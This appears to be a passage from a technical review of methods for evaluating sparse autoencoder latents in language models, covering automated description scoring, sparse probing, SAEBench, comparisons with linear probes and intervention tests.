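A study of this size can detect only fairly large differences. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08, so the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.2, which is equivalent to changing one latent in ten from "No" to "Yes". Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many ratings. The ratings are also impressions, since nobody checked whether the raters' explanations predicted where the latents would fire in new text.

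### Descriptions that predict firing

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced such a check in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. As Zhang and Wang (2026) describe in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, GPT-4 reads five 64-token passages on which a neuron fires most strongly, with the strength at each token rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short description. Given only this description and some new text, GPT-4 then predicts the strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. Researchers later applied the same procedure to SAE latents.

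Correlation depends mostly on the strong activations. If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the activations predicted from the description are 0, 0, 10 and 0, the correlation is 0.97 even though the prediction is zero for one of the two tokens that activated the latent.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced predicting activation strengths with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, knowing when it fires matters more than knowing how strongly. In their pipeline, Llama 3.1 70B generates a description from 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked. A scoring model then uses the description in one of two tasks. In detection, it predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether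 the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. Both tasks cost less than a fifth as much as predicting strengths.

Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts that activated the latents. The rank correlation between the scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for predicted strengths and 0.59 for detection.

The same latent can score very differently on different tasks. Paulo and colleagues report a latent in Gemma 2 9B described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scoring model could identify whether the marked words were verbs of this kind. It scored only 0.43 on detection, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because many sentences contain such verbs and the description did not narrow down which of those sentences activate the latent.

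SAEBench scores its version of detection by the share of correct predictions, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Zhang and Wang note that SAE designs rarely differ on this score by a statistically significant margin.

### Test sets that hide mistakes

A wrong description can get a perfect score if the test contains no examples that would expose the error. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If a researcher tests it on 200 random tokens, there is a 98% chance that it fires on none of them. In that case, a researcher using the description "mentions of Socrates" would predict "does not fire" for every token and be right each time. The description "mentions of penguins" would get the same score.

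Zhang and Wang apply this criticism to yes-or-no scoring in general, but Paulo and colleagues avoid the problem by testing each latent on 100 passages that activate it and 100 that do not. If half of the activating passages mention Los Angeles, a scoring model that follows the description "mentions of Socrates" gets 50 of them wrong and its accuracy falls to 75%, but if only one in 20 does, its accuracy is still 97.5%.

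A balanced test distorts the score in a different way, because it contains a far larger share of activating passages than ordinary text does. Suppose a scoring model, given a latent's description, accepts 90 of the 100 activating passages and 5 of the 100 others, for an F1 score of 0.92. If the latent fires in one of every 1,000 ordinary passages, then 100,000 of them include 100 that activate it. At the same rates, the scoring model would accept 90 of these but also 4,995 others, for an F1 of 0.03. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports frequency-adjusted F1 scores alongside the ordinary ones because latents' firing rates differ by orders of magnitude.

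The choice of non-activating text matters too. Gao and colleagues gave the example of a latent that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop" but has the description "stop". Random passages seldom contain "stop", so they seldom reveal that the description is too broad. A harder test uses passages that resemble the activating ones. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), people read a description and chose which of two similar texts activated the latent, without knowing which method had produced the description. They chose more accurately with descriptions from SAEExplainer, a system that uses latents' activations to train a model to write descriptions.

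Fuzzing tests can also be passed without using the description. In activating passages, the marks can follow the latent's real firings, but in non-activating passages a random sampler has to place them, so the two kinds of marking look different. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found this weakness in tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents. Across 1,001 stored tests of 500 latents, a simple rule that did not use the description reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for language models that were given it. A high score on these tests is weak evidence that a description is good. The paper does not show that published rankings of latents are wrong, since a shortcut that raises all scores may leave their order unchanged.

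### What the strongest examples leave out

Descriptions often come from the passages where a latent fires most strongly, and these may not represent the rest. If the imaginary latent fires at strength 10 on Socrates and at 2 on Los Angeles, its strongest passages all mention Socrates. The model writing the description gets no passages about Los Angeles, so it leaves that meaning out. If the test also uses only the strongest passages and some random ones, it won't reveal the omission.

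Paulo and colleagues had a model describe one latent from its strongest examples, and it wrote a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When the model saw examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow description scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93. The latent apparently responds partly to a string of letters, which wasn't clear from the strongest examples alone.

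Sampling the whole range can also make a description worse. For another latent, the strongest examples produced a description about food, often leftovers, that scored 0.89 on both tasks. Examples from the whole range produced a vague description about words near prepositions and articles that scored little better than guessing. Weak activations may lack a clear meaning, or the model may fail to find the pattern among so many different passages. In general, descriptions based on the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating text but worse at recognising weak activations.

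A newer system, *SAGE* (2025), splits the work of describing a latent among four GPT-5 agents (explainer, designer, analyzer and reviewer) and starts with four candidate descriptions instead of one. But these still come from the ten passages that activate the latent most strongly, so SAGE relies on later steps to find what those passages leave out.

### Scoring without a description

A low score may result from a poor description rather than from the latent itself. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore remove the description. They show an evaluator five short passages, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and ask the evaluator to pick out this "intruder". The four activating passages all come from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

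Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from TopK SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores ranked the latents in much the same order as theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but were usually lower. Paulo and colleagues found weaker agreement between fuzzing and human ratings, but in that comparison the people and the models did different tasks.

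An evaluator can often find the intruder even when the other four passages don't share one meaning. Suppose a latent fires equally often, and equally strongly, on Socrates and on Los Angeles. Half of the time, the four passages either all have the same topic or split two and two, so the intruder is the only passage whose topic no other passage shares. The other half of the time, they split three to one, and the evaluator must guess between the intruder and the single passage on the other topic. The expected accuracy is 75%, which is higher than the average that Paulo and Belrose measured for real latents. The intruder's highlighted tokens are also chosen at random, so the highlighting might reveal the answer, much as the marks on Neuronpedia do.

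Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the task to test whether a latent's meaning changes with activation strength. All five passages now activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time, compared with about 13% when the roles were reversed. If latents stood for single concepts that are either present or absent, strong and weak passages would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%. If strength measured how much of a concept was present, reversing the roles should have made little difference. The results suggest that many latents' weak activations differ in kind from their strong ones, though the asymmetry could also reflect how Llama approaches the task.

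For SAEs trained on vision models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard interpretability metrics did not correlate with one another or with an automated score based on image captions. A user study supported the caption-based score.

### The most dominant latents

Most evaluations give every latent equal weight when averaging. Zhang and Wang object that a few latents account for much of an SAE's activity, so a confusing latent does more harm if it is one of these than if it rarely fires. They derive five criteria from the purpose of a dictionary, which they take to be explaining a network in units that people can understand. Ideally, each concept has only one latent (non-redundancy), every concept has a latent (completeness), each latent represents only one concept (monosemanticity), no latent goes unused (no dead units), and few latents fire on any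 one input, so that a person can read the result (sparsity). They still measure completeness by reconstruction error, so this measure has the same weaknesses.

To find the latents that matter most, they define a latent's dominance on an input *x* as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

A latent's dominance on an input is its share of the total activation, so if three latents fire at 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang average each latent's dominance over all inputs, including those where it is inactive, so a latent can rank high by firing often as well as by firing strongly. They then divide an SAE's latents into quarters by average dominance and test 20 from each.

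For each latent, the language model Mistral-7B reads the 20 passages that activate it most strongly, without the activation values, and is told to describe the latent in at most 15 words. It then uses the description to rank three new passages, one each with high, middle and low activation. The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, and guessing would give about 17%. In a check on 80 artificial latents, this method always scored a correct description above one that swapped the high and middle cases. Yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22 of them, because both descriptions led to the same predictions about when the latent fired.

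A latent with a single meaning can still score poorly on this test. If it fires at nearly the same strength whenever its concept is present, nothing in the text distinguishes the high passages from the middle ones, so even a perfect judge would rank them correctly only about half the time. The test also leaves out rare latents, because Zhang and Wang require at least 80 passages in which a latent fires. They typically search about 1,600 passages of 16 tokens, so a latent must fire in about 5% of them. A latent for Socrates and Los Angeles, active on 0.01% of tokens, would fire only two or three times.

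Zhang and Wang sampled more than 28,000 latents from a benchmark of over 600 SAEs. The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, against 64.1% for the rest. The difference is statistically clear (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸) but small. With 20 questions per latent, it amounts to less than half a question. About 65% of the SAEs showed a gap in this direction, and the gap varied by design:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Second | Third | Least dominant quarter | First quarter minus the rest |
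|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.9 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.6 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 66.5 | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | 67.4 | 71.0 | 72.3 | −3.2 |
| ReLU with L1 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | 56.9 | 58.0 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 60.6 | +1.7 |

(P-anneal is a ReLU design whose penalty shifts during training from L1 towards a count of active latents.) The differences for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs were not significant. Zhang and Wang suspect that these SAEs were not sparse enough for a few latents to dominate, since the median Gated SAE had more active latents than the activation had dimensions. The SAEs that Zhang and Wang trained on GPT-2 Small were also an exception, with the dominant quarter 2.7 points ahead, but in an existing public set of SAEs for the same model it was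 1.4 points behind. In larger models, the dominant quarter was behind in 75% of the SAEs tested on Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those tested on three Qwen3 models, which is no more than chance would produce.

The gap persisted in several checks. In 28 SAEs, it stayed between 4 and 5 points whether descriptions were limited to 15, 30 or 60 words, so dominant latents did not merely need longer descriptions. It was 2.1 points when Zhang and Wang compared each dominant latent with a less dominant one that fired about as often. Using six SAEs, they also varied which models wrote and judged the descriptions. The average gap was negative in all four combinations, with sizes from 3.3 to 18.8 points. With the original models, these six SAEs had an average gap of 11.3 points, far above the benchmark's average, so this check is weak evidence about typical SAEs.

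A comparison with yes-or-no scoring raises more doubt, because marked-token tests of the same latents found no gap on two SAEs that had shown gaps of 11.8 and 9.5 points. Zhang and Wang conclude that the older yes-or-no method misses the problem. Another possibility is that dominant latents have meanings as clear as the others' but activation strengths that are harder to predict.

Experiments with known concepts help a little, because they need no language model as judge. In 71 of 105 SAEs trained on synthetic data, dominant latents were significantly less specific to one concept than other latents, measured by the gap between a latent's correlations with its best-matching and second-best concepts. Both groups correlated more strongly with the best combination of the form "either A or B" than with the best single concept, as one would expect from latents with two meanings. The average correlations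 were 0.62 and 0.45 for dominant latents, and 0.36 and 0.27 for the others, so dominant latents also matched single concepts more closely. Whether they count as less monosemantic therefore depends on whether one measures how well a latent follows its main concept or how much it responds to anything else. Zhang and Wang also report that dominant latents are more often near-duplicates of other latents.

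### A pattern, a complete description and a use

All these scores give evidence that a latent has a pattern someone can describe, but they do not show that the pattern is a single concept. For a latent that fires on exactly two unrelated things, the description "Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would score perfectly on detection. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that automated scores reward descriptions that list unrelated triggers. Their limit on length discourages long lists but not short ones like this, which is only six words.

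A high score also doesn't show that the description is complete. Detection usually starts from passages where the latent is known to fire, so it seldom finds passages that fit the description but don't activate the latent. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) looks for these by generating new texts similar to those that activate a latent and counting how often it fires. Eight of the latents studied had automated interpretability scores above 0.9 but did not fire on any of the generated texts. In three cases, this may have been because the generated text began with the words meant to activate the latent. Other latents fired reliably on the new texts and looked interpretable to the researchers despite automated scores of 0.6 or less. Absorption also causes latents to miss text that fits their description, as when the latent for "starts with S" fails to fire on "short".

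These scores do not show whether the network uses a latent, because none of them involves changing the network's activations. Dominance does not show this either, since it measures a latent's share of the SAE's activity and not its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B with no simple pattern in the text that activated it and a detection score of only 0.6. When they activated it artificially, the model produced words associated with reputation. Conversely, Chanin and colleagues found a latent for the word "short" whose description is obvious and accurate but does not indicate that the model relies on the latent to tell which letter the word starts with.

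## Tests against labelled concepts

Researchers can also start from a concept instead of a latent. They collect texts that people have labelled as containing the concept or not, and check whether any latent separates the two groups. This method doesn't require a description of the latent or a language model as judge, but it covers only concepts that people have labelled.

### Sparse probing

Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a label. Suppose the label is whether a news article is about sport. The procedure has four steps:

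1. Run the language model and the SAE on each article, and average each latent's activation over the article's tokens.
2. On the training articles, compute how much each latent's average differs between sport and other topics. Keep the *k* latents with the largest absolute difference.
3. Fit a logistic regression on those *k* latents.
4. Report its accuracy on articles held out from training.

The logistic regression turns the activations of the chosen latents into a probability:

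$$P(\text{sport}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 f_1 + \dots + w_k f_k)}}$$

Training sets the offset *b* and the weights *w*, and the probe answers "sport" when the probability is above one half.

The choice of *k* matters when an SAE splits a concept across several latents. Suppose 500 of 1,000 held-out articles are about sport, and one SAE has a single latent that fires on all 500 and on nothing else. A probe on this SAE scores 100% at *k* = 1. Another SAE has separate latents for football, tennis, cricket, golf and athletics, each firing on a different 100 articles. At *k* = 1, its probe correctly classifies 100 sport articles and all 500 other articles but misses 400 sport articles, for an accuracy of 60%. At *k* = 5, it scores 100%.

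As with the board-game properties, the low score at *k* = 1 doesn't prove that the second SAE is wrong, because the network may have no general feature for sport.

The selection step can also miss the best latent. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that ranking by difference in means favours latents with large activations. A latent that fires at 50 on 60% of sport articles and 40% of the rest has a difference of 10. One that fires at 5 on every sport article and no others has a difference of 5, so at *k* = 1 the procedure picks the first latent and scores 60% instead of 100%. They cite earlier experiments in which correcting for scale improved probes with fewer than 32 latents.

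In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested single latents on 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks and found the results quite noisy. They also used a program called Neuron-to-Graph to explain latents with short token patterns extracted from the text that activates them, and measured the patterns' precision and recall on new text.

### SAEBench

Most SAE designs since then have come with their own choice of tests. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, put eight evaluations into one suite so that researchers could compare designs on equal terms:

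| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the SAE spliced in |
| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts, from a description, which passages activate a latent |
| Sparse probing | How accurately *k* latents predict a label |
| Absorption | How much first-letter information sits outside the main latents for that letter |
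| Unlearning | Whether forcing latents to negative values removes knowledge of dangerous biology and spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting latents for gender, say, stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one concept's latents harms only the probe for that concept |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, and leave its language alone |

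The sparse probing test has 35 tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples.

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs for the comparison, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They used seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six sparsity settings. They trained every SAE on the same data in the same order.

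Autoencoders that reconstructed better at a given L0 did not reliably score better on other tests. With 65,000 latents and an L0 below 100, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. But P-anneal consistently beat Gated on absorption, and Matryoshka, fifth on loss recovered, scored best on most tests that involve labelled concepts.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) starts from a trained ReLU SAE for Pythia-160M and fine-tunes it with a new activation function, which improves reconstruction. Average probe accuracy on eight SAEBench tasks barely changed, from 93.69% to 93.71%. These probes used the full dictionary of 16,384 latents, so the result doesn't show whether individual latents became better or worse.

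### The Matryoshka comparison

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give figures for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Both SAEs have 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption score (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

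Someone choosing by explained variance would pick the BatchTopK SAE, even though it spreads each first letter over three latents on average and has ten times the absorption of the Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE does take about 50% longer to train.

Matryoshka SAEs were designed to prevent absorption, so the first-letter test favours them. But in the usual range of L0, they also did best on SCR, TPP and RAVEL, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. Above an L0 of 200 they often had no advantage, and ReLU SAEs in that range had the best overall scores at *k* = 1. The advantage on SCR also disappeared in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. They may be right, but the case for Matryoshka SAEs then rests largely on one layer of one model. The synthetic experiments don't settle the matter,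 since Matryoshka SAEs came first in one set and last in another.

Training details can also reverse a result. When Karvonen and colleagues first released the benchmark in December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to show less absorption than other designs. After they improved the training recipe, ReLU SAEs showed the most. They believe the earlier SAEs scored well because so many of their latents were dead.

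### How scores vary with width and L0

Wider dictionaries improved scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability in every design. Absorption got worse with width in all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and most other designs also scored worse on SCR. The same trends appeared in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that wide dictionaries split general concepts into narrow ones, as in the sport example. They trained every SAE on the same amount of data, so the widest ones may also have had too little.

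No single L0 suited every test. Low values often helped interpretability. High values improved reconstruction, reduced absorption, and raised RAVEL and TPP scores, which were still rising above an L0 of 400. Sparse probing and SCR scores sometimes peaked at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and advise against combining the eight scores into one number because the weights would be arbitrary. Researchers might reasonably choose different SAEs for editing a model and for reading its latents.

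### Words with several meanings

Words with several meanings provide another kind of label, because dictionaries already list those meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) introduces PS-Eval, a test built from 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The shared word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth.

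For each pair of sentences, the test compares the latents that fire most strongly on the shared word. They should be the same latent if the word's meanings match and different latents if they don't. A same-meaning pair with the same top latent counts as a true positive in computing F1. In GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although JumpReLU and TopK were meant to improve on ReLU's trade-off between reconstruction error and L0.

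F1 is a poor guide here, though. Suppose an SAE's top latent always stands for the word itself, regardless of meaning. It gets every same-meaning pair right and every other pair wrong, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. An SAE that gets 60% of the same-meaning pairs and 80% of the other pairs right also has an F1 of 0.67, but only this second SAE distinguishes meanings. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how often each design's top latent stands for a whole word. Looking only at the top latent also misses a weaker one that fires for astronomy and not for teeth.

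Minegishi and colleagues also report specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents, which doesn't reward the word-level SAE. Specificity rose in deeper layers even as reconstruction error got worse. The rise is probably due more to GPT-2 than to the SAEs, because a language model needs several layers to work out from context which meaning applies. A low score in an early layer could mean that the activations don't yet separate the meanings. A linear probe on the same activations would help show whether they do.

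### SAE latents against ordinary probes

Comparing SAEs with one another cannot show whether any of them is good. Karvonen and colleagues included a simple baseline, in which the probe uses single coordinates of the residual stream instead of latents. It reached only 65% accuracy in Gemma-2-2B, and every SAE clearly beat it. But residual stream coordinates are a weak baseline. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) instead uses coordinates from a singular value decomposition, and picks the best one for each label just as it picks the best SAE latent. These coordinates detected the labels better than the trained latents in all 18 comparisons (nine combinations of model and task, each at two sparsity levels), though some of the margins were negligible.

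The usual alternative to an SAE is a linear probe on the whole activation. An SAE's latents are computed from the activation, so they can't contain information that it lacks. They could still help when training data is poor, because a probe on a few meaningful latents is less able to fit chance patterns in a small dataset than a probe with thousands of weights.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets. The tasks included judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline made the front page and whether one sentence implies another. They probed the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs. The baselines were logistic regression on the full activation, logistic regression on its principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision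 trees and a small neural network. They scored each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kantamneni and colleagues simulated having to choose a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have overstated their performance. Under the procedure they used, adding an option can lower the result. If an SAE probe scores 0.94 in validation and 0.92 in the test, and logistic regression scores 0.93 and 0.94, adding the SAE probe changes the choice and lowers the test score by 0.02.

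With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. They then made the task harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** they cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- **Class imbalance:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
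- **Distribution shift:** on eight datasets, they tested on altered texts, such as translations or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in the first three settings, and ordinary logistic regression generalised better in the fourth. For label noise and distribution shift, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression because validation data would have been misleading. In their summary, they call these results substantially more negative than those they had published a few months earlier.

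A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting "living room" in English sentences, but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The description was therefore broader than the latent, which the English test set could not reveal. The latent may still match a real feature, since the model could well represent the English phrase separately.

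A latent can also predict a label without representing it. The best single latent for recognising headlines from the Obama years had an AUC of 0.78, but its description was about strings of numbers and mathematical notation.

Other researchers had reported an advantage for SAE probes, and the choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text instead of using only the last token. When they did the same on 60 datasets, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The baseline still used only the last token, however, and the share fell to 8.7% once they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who survey 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, agree that the baseline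 matters but caution against using it to explain all the differences between papers that also used different models, data and ways of choosing latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on Gemma-2-2B and found that newer ones tended to do slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers now use their datasets to test new designs. For example, *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports accuracy on these datasets and on SAEBench's own probing tasks.

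Losing to a linear probe is limited evidence against an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a dictionary of the model's true features might help only slightly on these tasks. A concept may depend on many features, and a probe trained on the label can weight all of them.

### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a task closer to safety work: detecting whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B was harmful. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They also turned some harmful-looking requests into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They tested the probes on new datasets with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

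Probes on SAE latents generalised worse than a linear probe on the residual stream, despite the expectation that a probe on a few latents would generalise better because it would have fewer chances to rely on accidental patterns. The residual stream probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Single latents did much worse. Probes on five or more latents were close to perfect on familiar data but lost accuracy on the new data. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

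Part of the problem was that the SAEs had discarded information. On familiar data, linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on the new data they scored 0.048 lower.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and don't choose between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, even in a perfect dictionary. The relevant latents may be missing or distorted. Or the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as the real ones, so a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the real ones. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten the linear probe.

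The team then made improving SAEs a lower priority and turned to other work, including comparing versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues say the probing result alone would not have been enough to prompt this change. They also cite other groups' negative results on steering models and removing knowledge from them, and the small number of convincing successes. The team kept SAEs as one tool among others, and Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

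### Finding concepts nobody has specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) reply in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong task. Probing and steering start with a concept the researcher can already name, and many methods work well in that case. An SAE proposes candidate concepts, which a linear probe can't do without labels.

Their main example is a method for finding out what makes people click on a headline. Researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, select the latents that predict clicks, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts, prompting a language model or the same procedure without the SAE, and human raters found them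 more helpful. An unreliable latent is less of a problem here than in a detector, because researchers can test the hypothesis by labelling the headlines directly.

While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues similarly found that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this using linear probes alone. Removing such accidental differences also helped the linear probe, so the comparison understates what the SAE contributed.

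Simpler methods can make some of the same discoveries, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. Three language models, voting on 1,000 of the sentences, rejected a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression identified many of the same errors. In another dataset, a latent that fired on full stops led the researchers to notice that ChatGPT's text ended in a full stop more often than human text did. They could also have learned this by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most. But a linear probe gives only one direction per label, while an SAE can reveal several separate patterns.

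Results from 2026 fit the distinction fairly well. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) looks for unsafe inputs by learning only from safe ones and flagging those that differ. Moving an anomaly detector from the original activations to SAE latents raised its average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), by contrast, a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the tests for that concept. The SAE did separate two properties of the signal that principal component analysis, which also needs no labels, had merged into one direction.

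Still, the failures on known concepts matter for discovery. Checking a hypothesis against the data catches false leads, but it can't reveal a concept that has no latent. If no single latent cleanly represents harmful intent, someone browsing the dictionary for dangerous behaviour could miss it. Researchers can count such omissions only for labelled concepts, and there is no obvious reason why unlabelled ones would be omitted less often.

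Success at discovery also depends on what one wants to discover. The headline hypotheses are about headlines, so they can be true even if the latents that suggested them match nothing the language model uses. Claims about the model itself need more evidence. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which latents for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before a model began the second line of a couplet. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme in advance, and the researchers confirmed it by intervening on the model.

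## Tests that intervene on the model

A latent can track a concept perfectly even if the network doesn't use that concept. Suppose one direction in an activation records whether the text is French, but the later layers don't use that direction to predict the next token. A latent along that direction would fire on French text and nothing else, so it would pass any test against labelled text. But setting the latent to zero would not change the network's predictions.

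Intervention experiments look for a change in those predictions. Researchers run the network, alter one or more latents partway through, let the remaining layers carry on, and compare the output with that of an ordinary run. If latent *i* fires at *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) and they set it to α, they usually add the SAE's reconstruction error back after decoding. The edited activation is then

$$x' = x + \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

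so only the chosen latent has changed. Without this step, the reconstruction error would also affect the output, and it would be hard to tell the two effects apart.

### Equal errors, unequal damage

The simplest intervention replaces the whole activation with its reconstruction, as is done to measure loss recovered. Two reconstructions with the same squared error can degrade the model's output by very different amounts. For example, if later layers multiply the first coordinate of an activation by 10 and the second by 1, an error of 0.5 in the first coordinate changes the result by 5, while the same error in the second changes it by 0.5.

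In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE reconstruction errors in GPT-2 small change the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced each activation with its reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the original activation, and used KL divergence to measure how far each replacement shifted the next-token probabilities. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions about two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in the directions that did the most harm.

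Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argue in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that Gurnee's random errors were too harmless a comparison, because they were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. They instead took the difference between two real activations, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. In layer 6, these errors changed the model's predictions about as much as the SAE's error did, though the match was worse in some other layers.

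SAE errors may therefore be no worse than other realistic errors of the same size. But the correction strengthens the case against using squared error to measure damage, because Lee and Heimersheim's realistic errors did more damage than Gurnee's random errors of the same size.

In one experiment, researchers pushed activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive at the time. Every set of SAE directions affected the output more than uniformly random directions did. Whether they also had more effect than realistic random directions depended on the SAE, and latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had more effect. A large effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches one of the network's features, since a random mixture of features can have an equally large effect.

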